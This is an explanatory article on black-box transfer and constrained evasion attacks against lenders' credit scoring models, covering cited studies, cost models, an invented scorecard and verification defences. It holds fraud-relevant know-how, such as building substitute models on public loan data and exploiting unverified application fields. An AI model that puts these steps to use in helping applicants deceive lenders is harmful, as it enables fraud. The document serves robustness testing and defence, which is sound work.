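# Black-box transfer attacks on credit scoring models and how lenders can verify robustness

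## How credit scoring models are used and what it means to attack one

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A lender runs data about the applicant through a scoring model and approves the loan if the score reaches a set level, called the cut-off. Lenders have worked this way for decades in consumer credit and small-business lending.

An applicant or a fraud ring may try to beat a scoring model by looking for changes to an application that raise its score without making repayment more likely. If they don't have access to the lender's model, they can build an imitation of it, find changes that work on the imitation, and submit the changed application to the lender. Researchers call this a black-box transfer attack. A lender that wants to know whether its model would withstand one may have little evidence beyond a test report from its vendor,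 the outside firm that built the model or supplied the test.

### From application to decision

A person applying online for a personal loan enters details such as their income, employer, time in the job and the amount requested. The lender then orders their credit file from a credit bureau, a company that gathers repayment records from many lenders. According to FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a study of the US market by a non-profit research organisation, the file typically holds personal details, public records such as bankruptcies, the repayment record on existing loans, current balances, and a log of inquiries about the person. About a fifth of US adults have too little information in their files for the most widely used models to score them, which is partly why lenders are interested in other data, such as the money flowing in and out of a bank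 account.

Applicants fill in the application form, but other people supply the information in their credit file. This difference largely determines how an attack can work, because an applicant can easily change an answer on the form but cannot change a past bankruptcy.

The lender's software first converts the application form and credit file into features, the numbers that the model takes as inputs. Examples include missed payments over the past two years and monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. That ratio can combine the two sources, with the debts from the file and the income from the form. The scoring model turns the features into a score, which the lender compares with the cut-off to decide whether the application goes through.

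*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes a working system that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used to decide on overdrafts. When a customer's payment exceeded their balance, the payment engine sent a request to the scoring system, which pulled data from a dozen sources and turned it into 46 features. If the model approved the request, the overdraft went through automatically. Otherwise, an employee reviewed the case and could overrule the model. The bank later checked whether the customer had repaid on time and used the outcome as the label for training and testing the model. The system handled more than 400,000 requests over 30 months.

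In this design, human reviewers checked only the applications that the model refused. If an application scored high enough, the bank found out whether the model had been right only when repayment fell due. The model's ordinary errors would also make an attack somewhat harder to notice. It classified about 80% of test cases correctly, so a customer who fails to repay would at first look like another of those errors.

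Many lenders cannot do all of this alone. FinRegLab cites a 2020 survey in which roughly 20% of institutions had no in-house staff for credit modelling. Score providers, technology firms and consultancies supply the missing expertise. Some sell diagnostic tools separately, and others include them when they build the model, so the lender gets its model and the evidence about it from the same firm. Financial firms outside the United States also rely on vendors, and not only for credit. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that third parties supplied a third of all AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. About 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because of third-party models.

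Validators are responsible for challenging a lender's credit scoring model. They may work inside the lender or for an outside firm, but they need enough independence from the model's builders to criticise it. In the United States, the current guidance on their work is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. Under it, validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with how borrowers actually behaved, and monitor it in use. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but they still treat validation of the vendor's product as an important part of managing model risk. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.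 On the day it was issued, the OCC, which regulates US national banks, also withdrew a 1997 text on how to examine credit scoring models, through a bulletin titled *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Either model validators or the security team could be responsible for deliberate attacks. *PermuteAttack* (2020), a paper on machine-learning scorecards, supports giving validators that responsibility. It argues that a model's weakness to small, chosen changes in its inputs comes from the algorithm itself, whether or not there is an attacker to exploit it, and is therefore a model risk.

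### Why scorecards and tree ensembles dominate

Most credit models belong to one of two families. The older is logistic regression, in which the lender estimates a weight $b_i$ for each feature $x_i$ from past loans and computes

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n, \qquad P(\text{repay}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A scorecard scales and shifts $z$ into a convenient range, so that each feature contributes some points and the score is their sum. Anyone can see from the points why an applicant scored low, which matters a lot in a regulated business. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes linear and logistic models as still important reference models for both regulators and industry.

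Tree ensembles are the other family. A decision tree puts an applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 30,000 or whether any payment was missed this year, and the answers lead to an end point with a number attached. One tree predicts poorly, so modellers combine hundreds. In a random forest, they grow the trees separately and pool the results, as BGL BNP Paribas did with 500 trees of up to eight levels. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

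The argument for using tree models is their accuracy. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026), summarising earlier comparisons, reports that boosted trees consistently beat both linear models and plain neural networks at ranking borrowers on modern credit data, and calls them a strong standard choice for production use. Their advantage can disappear when very few borrowers default. Baesens and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. On six large datasets, reduced so that 15% of borrowers defaulted, the boosting method CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. When the researchers removed defaulters until the default rate was 0.25%, CatBoost fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689.

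Boosting may also be losing its lead in performance. In the main comparison by Baesens and colleagues, across 14 datasets, TabPFN-3 narrowly beat CatBoost, scoring 0.764 against 0.750, but it underestimated the average default rate in every dataset. Its developers train TabPFN-3 in advance on large collections of mostly artificial tables, and a lender can apply it without further training. For now, the models already in use are what matter, and gradient boosting is well ahead among them. It made up 32% of all AI applications in the Bank of England's survey, which covers all of UK finance, not just credit.

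Because lenders use so few types of model, an attacker who knows nothing about a particular lender still has a decent chance of guessing which type it runs. The type also affects what an attack can exploit. In a logistic scorecard that uses a feature as a plain number, each one-unit increase in that feature changes the score by the same number of points. In a tree ensemble, a feature can change a lot without affecting the score, then shift it by crossing a single threshold.

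### What counts as an attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term evasion attack for changing the input to a trained model in order to change its prediction. (Tampering with a lender's training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.) The changed input, called an adversarial example, stays close to the original in some sense but produces the output the attacker wants. In credit scoring, it is an altered application whose score now reaches the cut-off. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat as applicants strategically altering the inputs they report themselves.

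The phrase "close to the original" comes from image recognition, where it means that a person would hardly notice the difference between two pictures. A loan application has no such visual test, so closeness depends on which features the applicant can alter, how far, and whether the altered application still obeys the rules of the data. The alterations an analyst assumes the attacker can make are called the allowed changes, and any claim that a model is robust is relative to them. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for instance, restrict their attacks to features under the applicant's control. A model that withstands attacks within those limits might still be fooled by an attacker who can also get a false entry into the credit file.

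Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. Few outsiders know this much, but NIST says white-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's internals and may only be able to send queries. A query is one submission to the real model together with the response, which might be a score or just a yes or no. Many attacks fall in between. NIST mentions an attacker who knows which features a model uses, and names finance among the fields where that knowledge matters, because the lender computes the features before passing them to the model.

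A black-box attacker can repeatedly query the real model and adjust the input after each response, or build a substitute that imitates the lender's model and design the attack on that. The second method is called a transfer attack. Because the attacker knows the substitute completely, they can use white-box methods on it and test ten thousand variants at no cost and without alerting anyone. They then submit the best candidate to the real lender. The attack succeeds to the extent that the two models make errors on the same inputs.

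*Foe for Fraud* (2025) used the internals of a logistic regression model to compute changes to fraudulent card transactions, then tried the altered transactions on a random forest, a type of model to which that method cannot be applied directly. Both models were trained on the same dataset, however, and a real outsider would not normally have the lender's data. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing transfer methods in image recognition also implicitly rely on such advantages, including access to the target model's training data. When a study reports a successful "black-box" attack on a credit model, it is worth checking what data and model access the attacker had.

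The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked applications whose decision changes as the attacker wants. A high rate can overstate the threat. Ghamizi and colleagues ran an existing attack on the BGL BNP Paribas system that flipped the model's output in 75% of cases, but every altered request broke the rules of the bank's data, so the rate of valid successes was zero. A low rate can understate the threat. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that known black-box attacks generally come with no guarantee of success, however well they do in practice. When one fails, the lender therefore learns more about that attack than about its own model.

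### Attack or honest improvement

Not everything that gets a refused application over the cut-off is an attack. Paying off a credit card can have that effect, and lenders want applicants to pay off their cards.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) discusses recourse, the advice a lender gives to people it has refused. It distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision flips, from improvement, where the person's real situation changes. If advice achieves acceptance without improvement, it shows the applicant how to fool the model.

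Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the same idea into symbols in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. An applicant's action $a$ changes the features by $\Delta x = G_x^{\top}a$ and the quality the lender cares about, here the ability to repay, by $\Delta y = G_y^{\top}a$. The matrices $G_x$ and $G_y$ describe cause and effect, including knock-on effects from one feature to another. If the score is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$, it changes by $w^{\top}\Delta x$. An action that raises the score is an honest improvement if $\Delta y$ is positive and an attack if $\Delta y$ is zero or below.

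The definition can apply even when an applicant does not lie. In one of the paper's examples, a person opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The accounts exist and the file is accurate, but the person is no better able to repay. The definition is harder to apply than to state, because a lender does not know $G_y$ and has to infer it from loans that went well or badly. The scoring model also receives only the features, so it returns the same score whether a reported increase in income is real or invented.

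### A small invented scorecard

Suppose a lender uses a simple additive scorecard with a cut-off of 620, and an applicant scores 607, so they need 13 more points. To make the features comparable, the scorecard measures each one in units of one standard deviation among the lender's past applicants.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Form | One unit more | +8 |
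| Amount requested | Form | One unit less | +6 |
| Stated time in job | Form | One unit more | +4 |
| Bureau features | Credit file | None possible | 0 |

If the analyst allows a change of one unit on one feature, no attack exists, because the highest reachable score is 615. If the analyst allows one unit on each of two features, only one pair works. Changing income and amount requested adds 14 points and raises the score to 621, while changing income and time in job adds 12 and reaches 619, one point short of the cutoff. Changing all three by one unit raises the score to 625. Whether the same model is robust for this applicant therefore depends on which changes the analyst allows.

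The scorecard also shows how an attack and an improvement can look alike to the lender, who receives an application scoring 621 in either case. Asking for a smaller loan is honest and probably makes repayment easier, unless the applicant plans to borrow the rest elsewhere. A higher stated income is an improvement if it is true.

The lender therefore needs to know whether it can detect such an attack from the application, the pattern of queries before it, or the repayments after it. It also needs to know whether it can bound the attack, which means proving a limit on how many points any allowed change could add to the score.

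## What an applicant can change and which changes are valid

To prove a limit on what an attack could achieve, a lender first has to specify which altered applications the limit covers. It has to list who controls each feature, which values the feature can take and how the features depend on each other, in a form that software can check. If the lender also wants to know whether the attack would be worth carrying out, it needs to estimate how much each change would cost.

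### Writing down the allowed changes

The list begins with the applicant-controlled features, which are the model inputs an applicant can alter. Deciding which features qualify takes judgement. Much of the research uses loan records from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online. Niewzwaag and colleagues used this data and let the attacker change annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance owed on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the card limit in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode. A lender that gets card balances from a credit bureau would probably leave both card features off its list.

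The results depend heavily on which features an attack can alter. In tuning runs where the attacks could alter any feature, two of them cut the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.78 and 0.74. When the attacks could make changes of the same size but only to those six features, none brought the AUC of any of the three models below 0.855.

Each feature also needs a range. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) limited each of 47 Lending Club features to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data. Categorical features need a stricter rule, because a Lending Club loan can run for 36 or 60 months but nothing in between. Attacks borrowed from image recognition ignore such rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one to network traffic records, and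 it put values as high as 247,739 into a feature that encodes the state of a connection. A version of the attack with the rules built in produced only valid values and took little longer to run.

Arithmetic links between features are the hardest constraints to enforce, and researchers often skip them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 38 enforced types and ranges, 33 considered which features the attacker could change, and 28 handled links between features. Only 13 did all three. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, points out that an altered loan record is not a realistic attack if its figures are arithmetically inconsistent.

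Simonetto and colleagues proposed a small language for writing such rules. It allows comparisons, the four arithmetic operations, "and", "or", and lists of permitted values. A later paper by three members of the same group, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, gives this example for Lending Club:

$$(\text{term}=36 \ \lor\ \text{term}=60)\ \land\ \text{open accounts}\le\text{total accounts}.$$

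Software can turn the rule into a penalty that is zero for a valid application and grows as the application moves further from validity:

$$\min(|\text{term}-36|,\,|\text{term}-60|)+\max(0,\ \text{open accounts}-\text{total accounts}).$$

An application for a 47-month loan that lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total would have a penalty of 11 + 2 = 13. The attack can search for changes that raise the score and reduce the penalty to zero.

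When nobody has written the rules down, an analyst can try to learn them from past data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an attack called CaFA, which extracts rules from the data, checks each altered record against them with a logic solver and adjusts any record that fails. If the learned rules are incomplete, the test can count impossible applications as successful attacks, which makes the model look weaker than it is. A worse error for a lender is learning a rule from a coincidence in past data, because the test then excludes applications that a real person could submit and the model looks safer than it is.

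### The loan instalment as an example

The Lending Club rules include the standard formula for a loan's monthly instalment. With amount $L$, monthly interest rate $R$ and term $T$ in months, the instalment is

$$I=L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

Suppose an applicant asks for 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. Since $(1.01)^{36}$ is about 1.431, the instalment is about 332. If the applicant asks for 9,000 instead, the instalment has to fall to about 299. Extending the original loan to 60 months would lower the instalment to about 222.

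Suppose the model gives better scores to loans with smaller instalments. An attack that ignores the formula might exploit this by proposing a loan of 9,000 over 36 months with an instalment of 250. No applicant could submit this, because the lender's software calculates the instalment from the other three numbers and would get 299. To lower the instalment to 250 over the same term and at the same rate, the applicant would have to borrow about 7,527. An attack that changes the four numbers separately will almost never satisfy the formula, which is why many published attacks flip many decisions but produce no valid applications.

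The whole problem can now go into symbols. Let $x$ be the features of a refused application, $s(x)$ its score and $t$ the cut-off. Let $M$ be the set of features that can move and $\Omega$ the set of rules. If $d$ measures the distance between two applications and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the analyst permits, the allowed changes lead to the set

$$A(x)=\{x' : x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\notin M,\quad x' \text{ satisfies } \Omega,\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}.$$

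The attacker wants an $x'$ in $A(x)$ with $s(x')\ge t$. If none exists, the model is robust for that applicant and those allowed changes. The purpose of exact verification is to prove that none exists.

The instalment has to be in $M$, even though the applicant never enters it, because it changes whenever the amount does. If an analyst leaves it out, the formula rules out any change to the amount at the same rate and term. The model would then seem robust to changes in the amount only because the analyst had accidentally excluded them.

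### The attack on BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model

Ghamizi and colleagues treated 16 of the 46 features in the bank's random forest as changeable and fixed the other 30, including features that the bank controls and features that summarise a customer's history. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the features, so they illustrate the rules for valid changes with substitute features, such as a debt rate that must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

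They first tried existing methods, including the attack designed for decision trees, which flipped 75% of decisions without producing a valid request. They also trained a neural network to imitate the forest and ran two gradient-based attacks on it, which follow the slope of the network's output to find the most effective changes. The reported success rates were 17% and 80%, but again none of the altered requests was valid. With rule checks added, the tree attack produced valid requests from 0.2% of the starting points and flipped decisions for about 26%, but it never produced a valid request that flipped a decision.

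Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates by repeated selection and mixing. For each refused request, it creates 40 copies with random values in the 16 changeable features. It compares candidates in pairs, keeps the better half, combines the survivors' values to replace the rest and randomly alters some of the results. It repeats this for 10,000 generations. "Better" means a lower value of

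$$2p+d+\frac{100}{a}+1000\,v,$$

where $p$ is the model's estimated probability for the "refuse" class, $d$ the distance from the original request, $a$ the overdraft amount and $v$ the average rule violation, with the terms suitably normalised. The large weight on $v$ makes validity the first priority, and the term in $a$ pushes the search towards large overdrafts.

The researchers ran the attack on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. For 17.2% of them, it found valid variants that the model approved. The headline figure of 8.45% counts only cases where an approved variant asked for more than 1,000 currency units, the amount at which the researchers considered an overdraft a concern. The attack produced more than 13,000 successful variants in total, because one refused request could lead to several.

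Every part of the formula mattered. Without the distance term, the search flipped more decisions but found no valid requests. This is probably because real requests obey the rules, and candidates close to a real one are more likely to do so too. Without the amount term, every starting point led to valid requests and almost 19% led to approvals, but none of the approvals was for more than 1,000.

The experiment favored the attacker. CoEvA2 used the model's probabilities, whereas a customer would see only the decision, and it could score up to 400,000 candidates for each starting request. It also set all 16 features directly, without accounting for how a customer would make those changes. The 8.45% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many refused customers could cheat the bank. The researchers also acknowledge that a longer search might find more successful attacks, so the figure is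 not an upper limit on the model's weakness.

They then added 4,000 of the successful requests to the training data, labelled as ones to refuse, and retrained the forest. When they ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 new starting points, it found none that succeeded. This is good evidence that the retrained model resists that search at those settings. The researchers tried no other attack on the retrained model, so the bank can't tell whether a different search would still find valid changes that work. A model that refused everyone would also have passed this test, so accuracy on ordinary requests matters too, but the paper doesn't report it for the retrained model.

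### What constrained attacks have done since

Attacks that respect the rules have become stronger and easier to apply since the BGL BNP Paribas study in 2020. MoEvA2, which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021, treats flipping the decision, staying close to the original application and obeying the rules as separate goals, so nobody has to choose weights for each bank. They tested it on Lending Club loans that borrowers had failed to repay, with 19 fixed features and 10 rules linking features. It succeeded on 97.5% of loans against a neural network and 41.5% against a random forest, although the two models predicted default about equally well. An attack that ignored the rules again produced no valid applications.

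Their retraining results make the BGL BNP Paribas defence look less general. Retraining cut MoEvA2's success from 41.5% to 3.9% on the random forest, but only from 97.5% to 85.2% on the neural network. When they retrained the network on examples from C-PGD, their own weaker gradient-based attack, MoEvA2 still succeeded 94.9% of the time. A lender that retrains against a weak attack may get very little protection from a strong one.

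Another defence was to add new features calculated from pairs of existing ones and require every altered application to keep them consistent. This halved MoEvA2's success on the random forest, to 19.7%. It may hinder a real applicant less, because the lender would calculate the new features itself from whatever the applicant submitted, so they would always be consistent. The rules make the search harder for an algorithm that changes each feature separately, but an attacker could avoid that difficulty by recalculating the new features after each change.

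*Constrained Adaptive Attack* shows that a model can withstand one attack but fail against an improved version of it. C-PGD had no measurable effect on five neural networks trained on Lending Club data. The researchers then improved it by adjusting the step size as the attack progressed, adding a second, random starting point and repairing equations at every step. The repair sets the left-hand side of a formula to the value of the right, as the lender's software would when calculating an instalment. The improved attack cut the share of bad loans correctly flagged from 68.3% to 0.2% on one network, but only from 66.4% to 55.5% on another, so the networks themselves differ in robustness. The paper also combines the new attack with MoEvA2, and this combination was the strongest in 17 of 20 tests across four datasets.

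Later work has extended these methods. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies them to pre-trained models similar to TabPFN. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports altered credit records that fool a model as often as earlier attacks did but follow the rules more closely. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) may be the most relevant to a fraud ring, because it looks for one change that works on many inputs, and its tests include loan processing.

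### Does the attack pay?

All of these attacks limit changes by distance, which has little to do with how hard a change is for an applicant to make. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' Lending Club sample, reported incomes ran from 0 to about 8.7 million dollars, with a median of 64,000. If an analyst scales each feature's full range to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 lets an attacker add about 870,000 dollars to an income but change the loan amount, which ran from 500 to 40,000 dollars, by only 3,950. (Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, which may have narrowed the income range.) Distance makes even less sense for categories, since there is no natural distance between renting a home and owning one.

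Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with money. They give each change a cost and add the costs up. An attacker with a fixed budget can use any valid change that fits within it. An attacker who wants a profit compares the total cost $c(x,x')$ with the gain $g$ from a successful attack and goes ahead only if

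$$g-c(x,x')\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest profit worth having. A large loan therefore justifies more spending than a small one, which a single limit for all applicants cannot express. Costs can also differ by direction, so that adding to an income is expensive and reducing it is free.

For data from the lender Home Credit, they assumed these costs:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
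| Income | $1 for each $1 added |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Facts that can change temporarily, such as car ownership | $100 |
| Facts that need a forged document or a lasting change of status | $1,000 |
| Score from an outside credit agency | $10,000 per step |

In the last row, the attacker pays to share the credit of someone with an excellent record, and each step closes half the gap to a perfect score. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95. This model assumes that applicants can alter their credit file but that doing so is expensive, which is arguably more realistic than strictly separating what applicants control from what they don't.

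Against models with no defence, the average successful attack earned $400,000 to $600,000. These amounts reflect the size of the loans more than the skill of the attack, because the attacker is assumed to keep the entire loan. The obvious defence is to ignore every feature an attacker could change. This removed 28 of the 33 features and lowered accuracy from 68% to about 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

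Models trained to resist attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on the Home Credit data, and at one setting those attackers earned more than before. Training that matched each applicant's budget to the size of the loan worked better. Even when set to allow attackers profits of up to $1 million, it cut attack success by 40% with no loss of accuracy. But the method needs a model with gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to the boosted trees that many lenders use.

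The main objection to cost-based models is that someone has to supply the prices. Kireev and colleagues based some of theirs on darknet market prices, such as $10 for a SIM card, but chose others, including the $1,000 and $10,000 figures, only as examples. They acknowledge that their defences depend on accurate estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains. They also left out features that depend on each other, so rules like the instalment formula never apply. A lender can partly address the uncertainty about costs by using the lowest ones it considers plausible, because a model that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one who has to pay more.

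*Constrained Adaptive Attack* keeps distance limits partly because a human reviewer may notice a large change. It notes that nobody has tested the competing measures of what reviewers would notice against human judgement. At BGL BNP Paribas, however, employees reviewed only the requests that the model refused, so they would not have seen a successful attack, however odd it looked.

### How verification shrinks the allowed changes

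Verifying an applicant's income or employment with an independent source limits what the applicant can manipulate more directly than retraining the model does. If a lender confirms income with the employer and uses the confirmed number, the applicant can no longer change the score by misstating income. The scoring formula stays the same, but an attacker has fewer ways to move the score.

The applicant from the invented scorecard scores 607 against a cut-off of 620 and can change each form entry by up to one unit. A one-unit change adds 8 points for income, 6 for the amount requested and 4 for time in the job.

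| What the lender verifies | Highest reachable score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 625 |
| Time in job | 621 |
| Income | 617 |
| Income and time in job | 613 |

Verifying income protects the lender here, but verifying time in the job doesn't, because changes to income and amount requested are enough by themselves. A lender can use this calculation to decide which checks to pay for, although the answer will vary between applicants and depends on the ranges being right. For example, if the applicant could cut the amount requested by two units, the score could reach 623 even with income fully verified.

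Many income checks allow some tolerance because pay varies from month to month. With income fixed, the applicant is three points short, which is equivalent to 0.375 units of income. If the lender accepts a stated income that differs from the confirmed one by up to that amount, the attack works again.

A document supplied by the applicant is weaker evidence than confirmation from an employer, because the applicant might forge it. Verification by document therefore makes the change more expensive but not impossible. Suppose the attacker would gain 5,000 from the loan and a convincing forgery costs 1,000. If the lender catches a share $q$ of forgeries before paying out, the attacker's expected profit is $5{,}000(1-q)-1{,}000$, which is negative once the lender catches more than 80% of them. The threshold would be higher for a fraud ring that could reuse the same forgery, and lower if getting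 caught carried a penalty.

Robustness tests should reflect these checks, but some don't. The Lending Club data records whether the company verified a borrower's income, and Niewzwaag and colleagues included this feature in their models. Their attacks could still change any borrower's income, even if it had been verified. A lender running a similar test could hold income fixed for verified applicants and report the results for that group separately.

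Verification also has to cover the applications that an attacker would send. If a lender skips the income check for small loans, an applicant can ask for a smaller loan and state any income they like. In the invented scorecard, asking for less also adds six points to the score.

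## How an attack built on a substitute model carries over to the real one

An attacker who knows which entries a lender doesn't verify still has to find out which changes to those entries would raise the score enough. A substitute model lets them find out before they submit anything to the lender.

### From outside data to a single application

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compared transfer attacks with attacks that query the real model repeatedly, using four tree-based models, none of them from finance. The researchers suggest that attackers who want to avoid detection might prefer a transfer attack because it needs only one submission, and that defenders, who can query their own model without limit, may find query-based attacks more practical. A lender's in-house test may therefore use a different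 kind of attack from the one the lender will face.

To build the substitute, the attacker needs records of past loans and their outcomes, such as Lending Club's public data. For *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, a forerunner of the 2024 paper with almost the same title, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) cleaned this data, leaving about 1.2 million loans. Each is marked as repaid or charged off, meaning that the lender had given up on collecting the debt. The attacker trains the substitute to predict repayment from features that the lender probably uses. The attacker never sees the lender's decisions, so any resemblance between the two models arises because both predict the same thing.

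The attacker then runs one of the constrained attacks from the previous section on the substitute to find valid changes that raise their own application's score.

The substitute cannot supply the lender's cut-off. In the invented scorecard, the applicant needs 13 more points but has no way of knowing it, having seen neither the 607 nor the 620. Someone who plans to send only one application has a reason to go well past the point where the substitute approves, and to make the largest changes that still look plausible. (An attacker could also train the substitute on the lender's own responses, but that takes queries.)

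### Why two models fall for the same change

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes how an input that fools one model often fools another with a different design or different training data, as long as both perform the same task. Researchers first saw this transfer in image recognition, in work that Christian Szegedy and others published in 2013, and the 2016 paper extended it to quite different kinds of model, including decision trees.

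Credit models meet that condition. They all predict repayment, and borrowers who default at one lender probably resemble those who default at another. A substitute trained on outside loans can therefore learn many of the same relationships as the lender's model, such as the link between heavy debts and missed payments. The two models also share a weakness. If higher income predicts repayment among honest applicants, both will give a higher score to an applicant who overstates income.

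Gradients put a number on this similarity. A model's gradient lists how fast the score rises with each feature, and it points in the direction of the steepest rise. Suppose the attacker moves an application a short distance $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient. The real score $s$ then changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla s(x)\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\lVert\nabla s(x)\rVert$ is the steepness of the real model at that application and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine, or alignment, is 1 if both gradients point the same way. At 0 the change does nothing to the real score, and below 0 it lowers it. In an additive scorecard the gradient is simply the list of weights, so the alignment is the same for every applicant and the formula is exact.

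A well-aligned change can still be too small to turn a refusal into an approval, because the real model's decision boundary may lie further from the application than the substitute's. This gives an attacker another reason to make a larger change than the substitute requires, which works best if the two boundaries are roughly parallel.

### The invented scorecard with its weights hidden

Suppose the attacker doesn't know that a one-unit change in income, amount requested and time in the job is worth 8, 6 and 4 points respectively. They know only that a higher income, a smaller loan and a longer time in the job all raise the score, which most people could guess. If each feature can change by one unit, the attacker changes all three and raises the score by 18 points to 625. Someone who knew the exact weights could do no better, so keeping the weights secret doesn't protect the lender from this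 attack.

If only two features can move, the attacker has to choose. Only income and amount together reach the cut-off, with 14 points, while the other pairs add 12 and 10. An attacker who picks a pair at random succeeds one time in three. A substitute improves those odds only if it ranks the features well enough, as these four invented ones show:

| Substitute's weights (income, amount, time in job) | Alignment with the real weights | Best pair on the substitute | Real score |
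|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4 | 1.00 | Income and amount | 621, approved |
| 9, 4, 5 | 0.98 | Income and time in job | 619, refused |
| 5, 9, 1 | 0.88 | Income and amount | 621, approved |
| 2, 7, 6 | 0.81 | Amount and time in job | 617, refused |

The substitute with weights of 9, 4 and 5 is more closely aligned with the real scorecard than the one with weights of 5, 9 and 1, but it leads the attacker to the wrong pair of features. Alignment averages over all the features, whereas success in this example depends only on whether the substitute gives time in the job the smallest weight.

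Keeping the weights secret gives the lender some protection, but only for applicants in a narrow range of scores between 605 and 610, where some pairs add enough points and others don't. An applicant who starts at 610 needs 10 points, which any pair will add, while one who starts at 605 needs 15, which is more than any pair can add.

### Tree ensembles as targets

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula above does not work on it. An attacker can still use a smooth substitute, such as a neural network, to compute feature changes, and rely on them to cross enough of the real model's thresholds.

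Suppose a lender's forest adds points when stated income exceeds 32,000, while the substitute adds them above 30,000. An applicant who earns 29,000 but states 30,500 raises the substitute's score but not the lender's. Stating 33,000 would raise both. With hundreds of trees, the thresholds are more spread out, so the score changes in many small steps, and a large enough change in stated income will cross most of them. Too large a change can also lower the score, because some trees may subtract points above a higher threshold.

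*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured this kind of transfer on loan decisions, although its purpose was to explain to refused customers what would have got them approved. The researchers found changes to customers' data that flipped a neural network's decision, then tested them on a random forest of 100 trees. Over 100 repetitions, 86.1% of the changes also flipped the forest's decision, and in 95.2% of cases at least one of the changes suggested for a customer did. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because both models had the same training set and the researchers counted only customers whom both had originally classified alike. The 95.2% figure also assumes that the attacker can try several changes, which someone with a single application cannot do.

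### Transfer between models trained on Lending Club loans

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives the most detailed results on credit data. The researchers ran the combined attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* on each of nine models, using loans that borrowers had failed to repay, and then tested the altered loans on the other eight. The table shows the share of bad loans that two tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient boosting), still flagged. VIME, RLN and STG are neural networks designed for tabular data. TabPFNv2 is an earlier version of TabPFN-3, and TabICL is a similar pre-trained model.

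| Where the attack was built | XGBoost still flagged | Random forest still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| VIME | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| RLN | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 36.8% | 34.8% |
| The other tree ensemble | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| STG | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| The target itself | 10.3% | 27.5% |

The drop from 67.9% to 10.2% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 85%, assuming the bad loans XGBoost missed before the attack stay missed. With STG as the substitute, the rate is only about 14%, probably because STG is hard to fool. The attack found few changes that fooled it, so there was little to carry over.

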